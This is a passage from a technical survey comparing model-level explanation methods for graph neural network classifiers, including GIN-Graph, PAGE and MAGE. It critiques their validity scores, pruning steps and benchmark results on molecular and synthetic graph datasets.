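Das and Heindorf note that training a separate model for each size takes significant computation, and they leave faster versions to future work. Using a single model for all sizes lowered motif coverage on DBLP from 0.882 to 0.730 but left the target-class probability at 0.999. By default the method returns one graph per class, but the code can also return the $k$ highest-scoring graphs, which could reveal more than one pattern if the pool is varied enough.

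## GIN-Graph: an adversarial generator and a score for invalid explanations

DiGNNExplainer generates a pool of graphs and uses the classifier only at the end. GIN-Graph, by Yue, Qu and Gan, trains one generator to produce graphs that look real and get a high target-class probability. The paper starts from the two non-mutagenic graphs described earlier, one nearly a complete graph and the other nearly a plain chain. Both score highly on target-class probability and embedding similarity, but a reader learns nothing from them.

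The two graphs differ from real molecules in their number of edges per node, which is easy to measure. Real molecules in this class average 1.12, while a chain of ten nodes has 0.9 and ten nodes all joined to each other have 4.5. Training GIN-Graph's generator against real graphs is meant to teach it to avoid such graphs. Yue's group also included edges per node in a score for finished explanations.

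### The generator and the discriminator

GIN-Graph is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a graph. The discriminator learns to tell real graphs from generated ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. If the generator's early graphs have far too many edges, the discriminator learns to reject dense graphs, and the generator has to produce sparser ones, even though no one has written a rule about density.

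*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) had already used a GAN to explain single predictions, with a generator that works from the original graph. A model-level method has no original graph, so GIN-Graph adds a loss computed with the classifier. In simplified form, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log D(G)-\lambda\log P(f(G)=c)$$

where $D(G)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $G$ is real. Suppose a nearly complete graph has $D=0.02$ and a target-class probability of 0.99, and a more ordinary graph has 0.5 and 0.80. With $\lambda=1$, their losses are 3.92 and 0.92, so the generator learns to prefer the ordinary graph. With $\lambda=20$, they are 4.11 and 5.16, and the preference reverses. The balance therefore matters as much here as the number of candidates does in D4Explainer. GIN-Graph changes it during training, and Yue's group also tuned $\lambda$ for each dataset.

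Both the discriminator and the classifier receive discrete graphs, in which every edge is either present or absent. The generator gets its gradients through Gumbel-Softmax, another name for the Concrete distribution that GNNInterpreter uses. GIN-Graph can generate edges of $k$ different types by choosing among $k+1$ options for each pair of nodes, where the extra option is no edge. It can also generate node types, which D4Explainer can't.

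The discriminator is a separate network, so it can detect faults that GNNInterpreter's similarity term may miss, such as a carbon atom with five bonds. It can learn to treat such atoms as a sign of a generated graph if the generator produces enough of them during training.

Like D4Explainer's denoiser, GIN-Graph's discriminator learns from the data and not from the classifier, so an explanation may contain features that are merely common in the dataset. Retraining the generator without the classification loss would show which features come from the data alone, but the published experiments do not include this test.

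### Pruning the training graphs

On the Motif dataset, making explanations resemble real graphs conflicts with showing the motif that distinguishes each class. The graphs average 57 nodes, and the motif has only four or five. When Yue and colleagues trained GIN-Graph on the original graphs, its explanations combined a sparse part resembling the base graph with a dense, fully connected part that the researchers matched to the motif. A reader could see that the class involves a dense cluster but could not tell which one.

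They therefore pruned the training graphs for Motif and Cyclicity. Each attempt deletes a fixed share of a graph's nodes, along with any nodes left isolated, and runs the classifier on the remainder. The smaller graph replaces the larger one only if the attempt succeeds. Pruning ends after a set number of successes or failures. The user can also choose a granularity $k$, the share of the graph to remove. With $k=0.8$, pruning a 57-node graph continues until fewer than 12 nodes remain or it reaches the failure limit.

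As printed, the paper counts an attempt as successful if the probability falls. This must be the wrong way round. Deleting the motif would be the quickest way to succeed under that rule, but the pruned graphs in the paper keep their motifs intact.

Yue's group found that deleting a tenth of the nodes at a time, with limits of 20 successes and 20 failures, was enough to stop the base graph from dominating. Twenty successes would reduce 57 nodes to about seven. Even with both limits at 50, pruning never reached the bare motif. The group infers that the motifs are not the subgraphs with the highest target-class probability. This agrees with the exact House-X graph that Vasilcoiu and colleagues generated, which scored only 0.62. Rounding could also have stopped the pruning early, since a tenth of nine nodes is less than one, and code that rounds down would delete no more nodes.

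Pruning changes what the discriminator learns to accept as real. On Motif and Cyclicity, its training graphs are fragments that pruning selected because the classifier gave them high probabilities. These fragments are already explanations of a sort, and for Motif they contain the right pattern before the generator is trained. Showing readers a few pruned graphs for each class would be a natural baseline for GIN-Graph and would require much less computation.

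Deciding whether to prune also requires knowing the important pattern in advance. Yue and colleagues warn that pruning is risky when that pattern is less clear. On MUTAG, pruning tended to keep the NO₂ groups but could break up the carbon rings, so the explanations no longer looked like real compounds. The main MUTAG experiment used whole molecules instead. Its explanations were mostly carbon, as real molecules are, but did not show that both NO₂ and NH₂ are evidence of mutagenicity, which Yue's group were looking for. The pruned molecules may therefore reveal more about the classifier than the realistic explanations do.

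### Removing the motif

To justify pruning, Yue's group first checked that the Motif classifier depends on the motifs. They measured its accuracy on the original graphs and again after deleting the motif from each one.

| Class | Accuracy with motif | Accuracy without motif |
|---|---|---|
| House | 99.21% | 0.17% |
| House-X | 99.80% | 0.00% |
| Complete-4 | 99.13% | 0.00% |
| Complete-5 | 100.00% | 0.00% |

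The second column still counts the original label as correct, but a graph without its motif belongs to "Others", so a good classifier should score near zero.

The removal test supports the conclusion that the classifier depends on something in the motif, which is narrower than Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the motifs are the only critical patterns for accurate predictions. Deleting a house removes its triangle, square, colours and neighbour counts together, so a classifier that relies on only some of these would produce the same table. Wang and Shen's near-misses had already shown that their classifier often accepts a graph without the exact motif. The removal test also lacks a control that removes the same number of nodes from the base graph, although an effect this large is unlikely to come from size alone.

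The check involves no generated explanations, so it does not directly measure GIN-Graph's fidelity. It makes the known motif a more reasonable standard for judging the explanations by eye.

### The validation score

Yue's group rate each explanation with a validation score that combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$v=\sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d},\qquad d=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

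Here $s$ is the embedding similarity, $p$ is the target-class probability and $d$ is the degree score. The degree score compares $x$, the explanation's number of edges per node, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the class. Because the three numbers are multiplied, high values for two of them can't offset a very low value for the third. The cube root returns the result to the original scale, so three values of 0.8 give 0.8 rather than 0.51.

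For the non-mutagenic class, $\mu$ is 1.12 and $\sigma$ is 0.044. A path of ten nodes has nine edges, so $x=0.9$, which is five standard deviations below the mean. The degree score is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.0000037. The path would get a perfect score of 1 on target-class probability alone, but with this degree score and a similarity of 0.92, its validation score is about 0.015.

When similarity and probability are both 1, the validation score is 0.85 at one standard deviation from the mean, 0.51 at two and 0.22 at three. In this class, one standard deviation corresponds to less than half an edge in a ten-node graph, so small differences in density can change the score substantially.

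However, a graph with a normal density can still be an invalid molecule. If one carbon atom is joined to nine others and two more bonds are added among those nine, the central atom has nine bonds, which is chemically impossible, but the graph has 1.1 edges per node and could score up to 0.97. Nitrobenzene, a real compound, has nine atoms and nine bonds when its hydrogens are left out, so it has 1.0 edges per node and can't score above 0.29. The score would have rejected both graphs in the original counterexample, but it measures whether the density is typical, so detecting atoms with too many bonds would still require a valency check.

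### Rerunning GNNInterpreter

Yue and colleagues used the validation score to compare GIN-Graph with GNNInterpreter on the same classifiers. They ran GNNInterpreter with 1,000 sets of hyperparameters and trained it for twice as long as GIN-Graph unless it stopped early. They ran GIN-Graph ten times, generating 100 graphs each time. The table shows the average validation scores of the best ten and best 100 graphs.

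| Class | GIN-Graph, top 10 | GNNInterpreter, top 10 | GIN-Graph, top 100 | GNNInterpreter, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| Non-mutagenic | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Lollipop | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.782 |
| Wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.765 | 0.486 |
| Grid | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.671 |
| Star | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| House | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
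| House-X | 0.934 | 0.090 | 0.675 | 0.009 |
| Complete-4 | 0.914 | 0.150 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
| Complete-5 | 0.813 | 0.477 | 0.698 | 0.049 |
| Red cyclic | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.260 |
| Green cyclic | 0.007 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Acyclic | 0.004 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

Among the top ten graphs, the methods are close on MUTAG, Shape and red cycles, and GNNInterpreter is slightly ahead on Wheel. The large gaps are all on Motif, where GIN-Graph had the advantage of training on pruned graphs. GNNInterpreter could use pruned graphs too, by taking its average embedding from them. Yue's group plotted the embeddings and found every bare motif far from the clusters of original graphs but closer to the pruned graphs. Testing both methods with the pruned graphs would show how much of the gap is due to the adversarial generator.

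The top-100 columns are harder to interpret because the two sets of runs varied in different ways. GNNInterpreter's 1,000 runs each used different settings, many of them probably poor, while GIN-Graph's ten runs used settings already chosen for the dataset. GNNInterpreter's score on Star falls from 0.918 for the top ten to 0.323 for the top 100, but in Vasilcoiu's replication, with weights tuned for the class, it succeeded on Star with all 100 random seeds. The fall therefore reflects how hard it is to find good settings, which is a real drawback, more than how well the method performs with them.

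A validation score also doesn't show which of its three parts is low. A House explanation with perfect similarity and probability would still score 0.119 if its density were 3.6 standard deviations from the mean. Vasilcoiu's team found at least one run for each Motif class with an average target-class probability above 0.99, but many of their graphs were much larger than the motif. GNNInterpreter's low scores are therefore compatible with high target-class probabilities, and publishing the three parts separately would show whether those probabilities were high.

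Yue's group could not reproduce all of Wang and Shen's results and attributes this to the loss of the original datasets and a lack of guidance on hyperparameters. The missing datasets probably mattered less than the hyperparameters. Vasilcoiu and colleagues found the trained classifiers online, and the code that generates the synthetic datasets. A newly generated dataset would contain different graphs, but its average embeddings should be nearly the same as the original's.

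The comparison also exposed a weakness in GIN-Graph. The method normally discards low-scoring explanations automatically, which would have given it an unfair advantage, so for this experiment Yue and colleagues relaxed the filter to remove only graphs whose density was more than five standard deviations from the mean. They report that it still removed many nearly complete graphs. The discriminator had therefore not stopped the trained generator from producing one of the two kinds of nonsense graph that motivated the method.

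Yue's group describe GIN-Graph's explanations for the green cyclic and green acyclic classes as acceptable and valid, but the ten best graphs for each class have average validation scores of only 0.007 and 0.004, respectively. Density alone can't account for scores this low. Any graph that passed the filter has a degree score of at least 0.0000037, so if its validation score is 0.007, its similarity multiplied by its probability is at most about 0.09, and at least one of the two must be below about 0.3. A graph can contain a green cycle, and so look right to a person, while the classifier gives "green cyclic" a low probability or embeds the graph far from that class. That would be a failure for GIN-Graph, because it is meant to explain the classifier.

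### Penalising a correct motif

The degree score assumes that a good explanation has the density of a whole graph. This is reasonable for molecules, where a reader wants to recognise the whole graph, but doubtful for Motif, where the best explanation would be the motif alone. Motif graphs average about 1.36 edges per node. The next table shows the highest validation score that each bare motif could get with that mean and an assumed standard deviation of 0.1.

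| Motif | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node | Highest possible score | GIN-Graph, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.970 |
| House-X | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.934 |
| Complete-4 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.914 |
| Complete-5 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.813 |

Under these assumptions, a perfect Complete-5 explanation would score close to zero, and the relaxed filter would discard it for being more than six standard deviations from the mean. Attaching a chain of nine irrelevant nodes would lower the density to 1.36 and remove the penalty, even though it would make the explanation worse.

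The published scores are all higher than these limits, so at least one assumption must be wrong for GIN-Graph's best graphs. Those graphs may include extra nodes, or Yue's group may have computed the means and standard deviations on the pruned graphs. Yue's group doesn't say which, but the pruned graphs seem more likely, since the generator learned to imitate them and even its top 100 Complete-5 graphs averaged 0.698. A larger standard deviation is a less likely explanation, because a bare Complete-5 could reach 0.813 only if the standard deviation were at least 0.57, which is very large for graphs with a mean of 1.36.

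Using pruned graphs would reduce the bias but not remove it. Pruning always left some extra nodes around the motif, and each node attached by a single edge lowers the density of a Complete-5 graph, so the bare motif would still be denser than the average pruned graph. Complete-5 has the lowest of GIN-Graph's four Motif scores in the top ten, which fits this bias, but lower similarity or probability could also be the cause.

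*Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* proposes a measure called Coverage that avoids density altogether. For each graph that the classifier assigns to the class, it finds the explanation with the closest embedding. Coverage is the share of graphs whose closest explanation lies within a set distance $r$:

$$\text{Cov}_c(r)=\Pr\left(\min_k\lVert\phi(G)-\phi(M_k)\rVert\le r\right)$$

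Here $\phi$ gives a graph's embedding and $M_1,\ldots,M_K$ are the explanations. A set of near-identical explanations will get low Coverage if the class has several distinct patterns. Coverage is therefore useful for checking a GAN, because GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces variations of a single output. The validation score rates one graph at a time, so it can't detect mode collapse.

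Coverage may still penalise a bare motif, because it also compares the explanation with whole graphs. In Yue's plot, the motifs lay far from the original graphs of their own classes, so a correct Complete-5 explanation might cover few graphs or none. A fairer test for small motifs would attach each explanation to ordinary base graphs, as Wang and Shen did with their near-misses, and count how often the classifier assigns the target class. The bare Complete-5 motif would do well on this test, and adding a chain of irrelevant nodes would not improve its score.

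## PAGE and MAGE: explanations assembled from pieces of real graphs

GIN-Graph's generator can place an edge between any two nodes, and its discriminator discourages bad edges but doesn't rule them out. PAGE and MAGE instead build explanations from pieces of real graphs. PAGE uses a subgraph of a training graph as its explanation. MAGE breaks molecules into fragments and joins the fragments into new molecules.

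### Choosing representative graphs

In *PAGE*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2022) assume that the training set already contains the pattern they are looking for. They also want a method whose steps a person can follow, so PAGE trains no second neural network.

PAGE collects the embeddings of all the training graphs that the classifier assigns to the target class and groups them with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats them as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters and estimates the centre and spread of each. It then takes the $k$ graphs nearest the centre of each cluster. Shin's team used two clusters per class and three graphs per cluster.

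Clustering avoids a weakness of GNNInterpreter's average class embedding, which can fall between two patterns and resemble neither. In the synthetic dataset BA-house, graphs in the target class have either one or two houses attached to a random base graph. The classifier only had to detect whether a house was present, but the embeddings of one-house and two-house graphs formed separate clusters, and PAGE returned an explanation for each. This case is easy because the classifier adds up its node vectors, so a second house changes the total considerably.

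To support clustering, the paper also proves that two graphs get the same embedding if their nodes have the same kinds of surroundings in the same numbers. But the method also relies on the converse, that graphs with different patterns get different embeddings, which the proof doesn't cover.

The user has to set the number of clusters. Shin and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, since nobody knows beforehand how many patterns a class contains.

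### Matching nodes across graphs

PAGE next looks for a part that the three representative graphs share. It takes one node from each graph and computes a matching score from their embeddings $u$, $v$ and $w$:

$$s(u,v,w)=\sum_j u_jv_jw_j$$

Suppose that PAGE has already matched one carbon atom in each of three molecules, and that every embedding has just two numbers (all invented). The next match must come from the neighbours of those carbons:

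| Molecule | Neighbours and their embeddings |
|---|---|
| First | Ring carbon (2, 1), side-chain carbon (0, 1) |
| Second | Ring carbon (2, 1), nitrogen (1, 1) |
| Third | Ring carbon (1, 2) |

There are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations. Two of them pair the nitrogen with carbons, and PAGE gives a score of zero to any combination of nodes with different features. The three ring carbons score 2·2·1 + 1·1·2 = 6. Swapping in the side-chain carbon gives 0·2·1 + 1·1·2 = 2. PAGE therefore adds the ring carbons to the match and moves on to their neighbours. (The real method also normalises the scores, which this example leaves out.)

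When the match reaches a size limit or the search runs out of steps, PAGE cuts the matched nodes and the edges between them out of each molecule, which gives three candidate subgraphs. PAGE runs the search five times from different starting nodes and selects, from the resulting 15 candidates, the one to which the classifier assigns the highest target-class probability.

The score increases with the size of the embedding values as well as with their agreement. Three nodes with the embedding (3, 0) score 27 and three with (1, 0) score 1, although the embeddings within each set are identical. This may do little harm, because nodes with large embeddings also contribute most to a summed graph embedding. Negative values would be a worse problem, since three identical entries of −2 multiply to −8 and count as a mismatch.

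Matching also requires nodes that recur. Shin's team tried PAGE on Graph-SST2, a set of sentiment-labelled sentences in which each word is a node with a vector of several hundred numbers. They could not extract a common subgraph, so they ran only the first phase, which produced a few representative sentences, most of them very short.

### PAGE against XGNN

Shin and colleagues compared PAGE with XGNN on six datasets. BA-grid resembles BA-house but has grids instead of houses. Benzene has 12,000 molecules, labelled by whether they contain a six-carbon ring, and Solubility has 708 molecules. MNIST-sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of 75 patches. The dataset the paper calls MUTAG is Mutagenicity, because it has 4,337 molecules.

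| Dataset | PAGE, accuracy | XGNN, accuracy | PAGE, faithfulness | XGNN, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-house | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.734 | −0.404 |
| BA-grid | 0.857 | 0.320 | 0.564 | −0.164 |
| Benzene | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.236 | −0.309 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.909 | 0.688 | 0.443 | 0.250 |
| Solubility | 0.329 | 0.234 | 0.216 | 0.098 |
| MNIST-sp | – | – | 0.818 | 0.127 |

Accuracy is the number of nodes and edges that the explanation shares with the pattern known to decide the class, divided by the number that appear in either. The paper also reports density, and the two figures together show what some of the graphs looked like. PAGE's results on BA-house fit an explanation with nine nodes and 12 edges that includes a complete house, since (5 + 6)/(9 + 12) = 0.524. The extra parts, which may have been a second house, lowered its accuracy. XGNN's results fit a graph with nine nodes and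 ten edges that shares only a triangle with the house. On BA-grid, PAGE seems to have found a three-by-three grid with one corner missing.

The synthetic data made PAGE's task easier. The node features record whether a node belongs to the base graph or to the motif, and PAGE matches only nodes with identical features, so it can't match a base-graph node to a motif node.

To test faithfulness, the team trained eleven classifiers on data with 0% to 50% of the labels corrupted, in steps of 5%, and checked whether the more accurate ones gave the explanation a higher target-class probability. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of classifier pairs that accuracy and probability put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. PAGE's 0.564 on BA-grid means that 43 of the 55 pairs agreed and 12 did not.

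This is a poor test of fidelity. Someone who ignored the classifiers and drew a perfect grid would probably do very well on it, because better classifiers recognise grids better. A method that found whatever each classifier responds to would get high probabilities from good and bad classifiers alike, so its tau could be near zero. Both measures therefore reward explanations that match the rule behind the dataset. The paper's "consistency" measure, the standard deviation of the explanation's probability across classifiers of different sizes, has a similar problem. XGNN got the best score on MNIST-sp because nearly all its probabilities were close to zero.

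Another experiment suggests that PAGE can learn a lot from the data alone. Using ten random training graphs and no clustering, PAGE still found the carbon ring in all five trials on Benzene and the complete house in four out of five on BA-house. Every molecule in the Benzene class contains the ring by definition, so a search for common parts would probably find it even if the classifier relied on something else.

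Sayan Saha and Sanghamitra Bandyopadhyay reran PAGE in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, with ten explanations per class. On the smaller MUTAG set, PAGE and XGNN had nearly the same Coverage for mutagens, at 0.778 and 0.773, and XGNN had higher Coverage for non-mutagens, at 0.885 against 0.823. Both differences are within the margins of error, which were 0.117 and 0.185, so these results don't show which of the two methods is better. GNNInterpreter had lower Coverage than both for each class.

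Results on the other datasets were mixed. On IMDB-Multi, which labels networks of actors by film genre, PAGE's target-class probabilities ranged from 0.855 to 0.955 and GNNInterpreter's from 0.650 to 0.754. GNNInterpreter did better on the discussion threads of Reddit-Binary, with 0.844 and 0.975 against PAGE's 0.776 and 0.745. Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspect that PAGE's subgraph search fails on graphs that large. XGNN produced only single nodes or lines on both datasets, much as it did in Wang and Shen's experiments on Is_Acyclic.

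### MAGE: splitting molecules into motifs

PAGE can return only a subgraph that already exists, but *MAGE*, by Zhaoning Yu and Hongyang Gao, builds new molecules from existing parts. It first cuts the bridge bonds, which connect a ring to another group of atoms. In nitrobenzene, cutting the bond between the ring and the nitrogen leaves a six-carbon ring and a nitro group. MAGE can then use the ring as a single building block, whereas XGNN has to build a ring one edge at a time.

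MAGE then estimates how much each motif matters to each class. It runs the classifier on every motif by itself to get an embedding $h_m$, and combines the embeddings of a molecule's motifs using weights $\alpha$ that add up to one:

$$h'_G=\sum_{m\in G}\alpha_{G,m}h_m$$

A small attention layer learns weights for which the classifier makes the same prediction from $h'_G$ as from the molecule's real embedding. A motif's score for class $r$ is its weight times the class probability, averaged over the $N_m$ molecules that contain it:

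$$S_{m,r}=\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{G\ni m}\alpha_{G,m}P(r\mid G)$$

Suppose a nitro group appears with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in two molecules whose probabilities of being mutagenic are 0.9 and 0.7. Its score for "mutagenic" is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7)/2 = 0.57, and its score for "non-mutagenic" is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3)/2 = 0.13.

MAGE keeps every motif whose score exceeds a threshold. Yu and Gao got their best results for mutagens at 0.10, and the nitro group in this example would pass that threshold for both classes. The score measures how prominent a motif is in a class but doesn't compare the classes, so a ring that is equally common in the two can pass for both. The filter is also lenient, keeping 1,206 motifs for the mutagenic class at 0.10 and 1,073 even at 0.20. This list of "class-specific" motifs is far too long to serve as an explanation, so the reader depends on how the generator uses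 it.

### Joining the motifs

MAGE's generator is a variational autoencoder, the type of network that Das and Heindorf used as a baseline for DiGNNExplainer. MAGE trains one for each class, on the molecules the classifier assigns to that class. MAGE rewrites each molecule as a tree whose nodes are the selected motifs and any leftover bonds. The network learns to compress the tree into a vector and then rebuild it, predicting at each node whether to attach another piece and, if so, which one.

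To explain a class, MAGE draws a random vector and decodes it into a tree of motifs. The tree specifies which motifs are neighbours but not which atoms join them. For each motif, MAGE therefore lists the possible ways of connecting it to its neighbours, discards the chemically impossible ones, and keeps the one with the highest target-class probability.

The training loss combines a term for accurate reconstruction and a term that rewards trees which the classifier would assign to the target class and whose embeddings match those of the molecules.

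### Validity and class probability

Yu and Gao tested MAGE on six sets of molecules and reran XGNN and GNNInterpreter with their official code. The three PTC datasets record whether compounds cause cancer in male rats (MR), male mice (MM) or female mice (FM). AIDS comes from an antiviral screening programme, and NCI-H23 records activity against lung cancer cells. Validity is the share of chemically valid molecules in each of the two classes. The probabilities are averages over both classes, with 1,000 explanations per class.

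| Dataset | XGNN, validity | GNNInterpreter, validity | MAGE, validity | XGNN, probability | GNNInterpreter, probability | MAGE, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.11, 0.21 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.996 |
| PTC_MR | 0.70, 0.21 | 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| PTC_MM | 0.49, 0.56 | 0.15, 0.20 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.987 |
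| PTC_FM | 0.48, 0.37 | 0.13, 0.08 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| AIDS | 0.92, 0.71 | 0.09, 0.08 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.962 | 0.729 | 0.989 |
| NCI-H23 | Out of memory | 0.59, 0.62 | 1.00, 1.00 | Out of memory | 0.994 | 0.994 |

MAGE achieves perfect validity because its decoder applies a hand-written chemical check, like XGNN's valency rule, and discards every impossible combination. The paper attributes this to the use of valid substructures, but two valid pieces can still form an invalid molecule if the atom that joins them has no free bond. The motifs do ensure that rings and other groups appear whole.

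XGNN's low validity is puzzling. XGNN doesn't generate bond types, so Yu and Gao gave all of its edges the default type from the chemistry toolkit RDKit. If that default were a single bond, any graph that obeyed XGNN's valency rule should have counted as valid. Either the default was something else, or the limits on neighbours in the rerun didn't match the elements' real valencies. GNNInterpreter has no valency rule, and Yu and Gao report that many of its graphs were disconnected.

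The differences in probability are much smaller. MAGE had the highest average probability in 10 of the 12 classes, but usually by only a few hundredths. The main exception was one AIDS class, where GNNInterpreter averaged 0.460 with a standard deviation of 0.498. A standard deviation that large means that nearly every graph scored close to 0 or 1, so the search failed slightly more often than it succeeded.

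Yu and Gao also tested a variant that skips the attention layer and keeps any motif that the classifier scores above 0.9 when given that motif alone. It averaged 0.989 on Mutagenicity, against 0.996 for the full method. Yu and Gao write that MAGE beats this variant in every class, but their results table shows the variant ahead on one AIDS class, with 0.994 against 0.990. Removing the classifier's part of the training loss also made little difference, and the two Mutagenicity classes scored 0.983 and 0.989 without it.

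High scores are easy to reach here because the classifier is used to select the training molecules and used again for selection when the decoder joins the pieces. The classifier's average probability for the real molecules assigned to each class would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper reports that none of MAGE's explanations was identical to a training molecule.

### What observed pieces can miss

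Both methods assume that the classifier responds to a motif, a subgraph that recurs in the data. Yuan and colleagues wrote in the XGNN paper that nobody yet knew whether GNNs rely on motifs or on other information in the graph. Later work has found classifiers of both kinds. Müller's mutagenicity classifier, for example, counts atoms with three well-connected neighbours, a count that is not a property of any single motif.

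Saha and Bandyopadhyay's 4Shapes dataset provides a clearer case. It has four classes of random graphs, each with a different shape attached. For one class, the classifier gave random graphs with no attached shape a higher target-class probability than it gave the correct shape. The classifier, which had 93% test accuracy, had apparently learned to choose this class when the other three shapes were absent. PAGE looks for what the class's graphs have in common, so it could easily return the correct shape, and a reader would conclude that the classifier detects it. MAGE would have the same difficulty, because no piece of a graph can represent the absence of other pieces.

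Wang and Shen's experiment with House-X is the strongest evidence for letting a method place edges freely, because an explanation that didn't match the motif led them to a real weakness in the classifier. PAGE would probably have extracted a correct House-X from a training graph without revealing that weakness. Its explanation would also have scored higher on Shin's accuracy measure than the one that revealed it.

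Wang and Shen themselves make the main counterargument, that users mostly care about the graphs a classifier will actually receive. For a laboratory that screens compounds similar to the training set, MAGE's restriction removes explanations that would waste a chemist's time.

The argument is weaker for new patterns that a classifier could plausibly encounter in use, such as ones like the House-X near-misses. Shin and colleagues motivate PAGE by noting that a deployed classifier will probably encounter graphs unlike any in its training data, and that a model-level explanation should help predict its behaviour on them. A method that draws only on the training data is poorly suited to this.

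Pieces of real graphs can still be unlike the graphs the classifier was trained on. A six-carbon ring is common inside molecules, but few training molecules consist of the ring alone, and MAGE relies on the classifier's embeddings of such isolated fragments. PAGE also scores its candidates as separate graphs to choose between them. In Yue's experiments, isolated motifs had embeddings far from those of the graphs they came from.

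How much the restriction to observed pieces matters depends on how the inputs are chosen. If chemists used a mutagenicity classifier to guide an automated search for safe new compounds, the search would favour any structure the classifier scores as safe, including structures absent from the training data. The chemists would need to know about those structures before the search found them, but neither PAGE nor MAGE is designed to look beyond the observed pieces.

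## Fidelity, validity and cost compared

Each system's way of keeping its graphs realistic has a drawback. PAGE and MAGE restrict where edges can go, XGNN needs someone to write rules, and the diffusion methods need a dataset to imitate. The table lists these drawbacks alongside what each system needs from the classifier. "Outputs" are class scores or probabilities, and "training graphs" are the classifier's training data or something very similar.

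| System | How it generates the graph | Source of validity | Supported features | Access needed | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | Adds one edge at a time, trained by reinforcement learning | Hand-written rules | One categorical type per node, no edge features | Outputs | Stalled at two nodes on Is_Acyclic |
| GNNInterpreter | Adjusts edge and feature probabilities by gradient ascent | Similarity to the class's average embedding | Discrete or continuous, on nodes and edges | Outputs, gradients, embeddings, training graphs | Results vary widely with the random seed |
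| D4Explainer | Denoises a random graph, keeping the best candidate in each round | Denoiser trained on the dataset | Node features supplied by the user, no edge features | Outputs, training graphs | Disconnected graphs on BA-3Motif |
| DiGNNExplainer | Generates a pool by diffusion and picks the best graph | Diffusion models trained on the dataset, check on permitted edges | Several node types, with discrete or continuous features | Outputs, training graphs | Cannot find a pattern missing from its pool |
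| GIN-Graph | Turns random numbers into a graph with a trained generator | Discriminator, filter on edges per node | Discrete or continuous on nodes, discrete on edges | Outputs, gradients, embeddings, training graphs | Scores near zero for two of three Cyclicity classes |
| PAGE | Cuts a shared subgraph out of training graphs | Real subgraphs | Node features that recur exactly | Outputs, embeddings, training graphs | Cannot show a pattern absent from the data |
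| MAGE | Joins fragments of real molecules | Real fragments, chemical check | Molecules only | Outputs, gradients, embeddings, training graphs | Cannot show that the classifier relies on an absence |

XInsight builds graphs in the same way as XGNN and needs the same access, but it has no rules to stop impossible bonds.

What the user can access, in both the model and its training data, can determine the choice of method before fidelity or cost is considered. Suppose a company sells toxicity predictions through a website that returns only probabilities. XGNN can explain that classifier if the user knows which atom types it accepts. D4Explainer and DiGNNExplainer can too, if the user has similar molecules to train them on. GNNInterpreter can't, because it needs the classifier's gradients and embeddings. But it uses the training graphs only to compute an average embedding for each class, so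 a hospital that can't release its patients' data might still be able to release those averages.

### Why the published scores give no ranking

Wang and Shen found that GNNInterpreter's graphs scored higher than XGNN's, and Chen and colleagues found the same for D4Explainer's on most datasets. These results don't rank all three main families, because XGNN's scores vary too much between papers to compare the other two methods through it. The rows below give average target-class probabilities from Wang and Shen, Chen and colleagues, Yu and Gao, and Das and Heindorf, in that order.

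| Dataset | XGNN | Other method | Other method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.986 and 0.991 | GNNInterpreter | 1.000 and 1.000 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.523 to 0.875 | D4Explainer | 0.832 to 0.920 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.941 | GNNInterpreter | 0.924 |
| MUTAG | 0.952 | DiGNNExplainer | 1.000 |

D4Explainer beat XGNN at every graph size on Mutagenicity, but Yu and Gao reported a higher figure for XGNN on that dataset than D4Explainer's best. XGNN was also slightly ahead of GNNInterpreter on Mutagenicity, the reverse of their order on MUTAG.

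Part of the variation comes from the data and the classifiers. "MUTAG" and "Mutag" can mean 188 or 4,337 molecules, and the review *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) uses a "MUTAG" of 2,951. The classifiers range from a GCN on the smallest set to a graph transformer in the review, and their probabilities aren't directly comparable. An overconfident classifier gives nearly every graph a probability close to 0 or 1, so any search that ends on the right side of the decision boundary scores almost 1. A less confident classifier might give the same graph 0.85.

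The size of the explanation matters even more. XGNN's score on Mutagenicity rose from 0.523 to 0.875 when Chen and colleagues raised the limit from six atoms to eight. That increase of 0.35 is much larger than the gap between XGNN and GNNInterpreter on MUTAG, which was at most 0.014. GNNInterpreter's mutagenic example has five nitro groups, and therefore at least 15 atoms, while D4Explainer's explanations never had more than eight.

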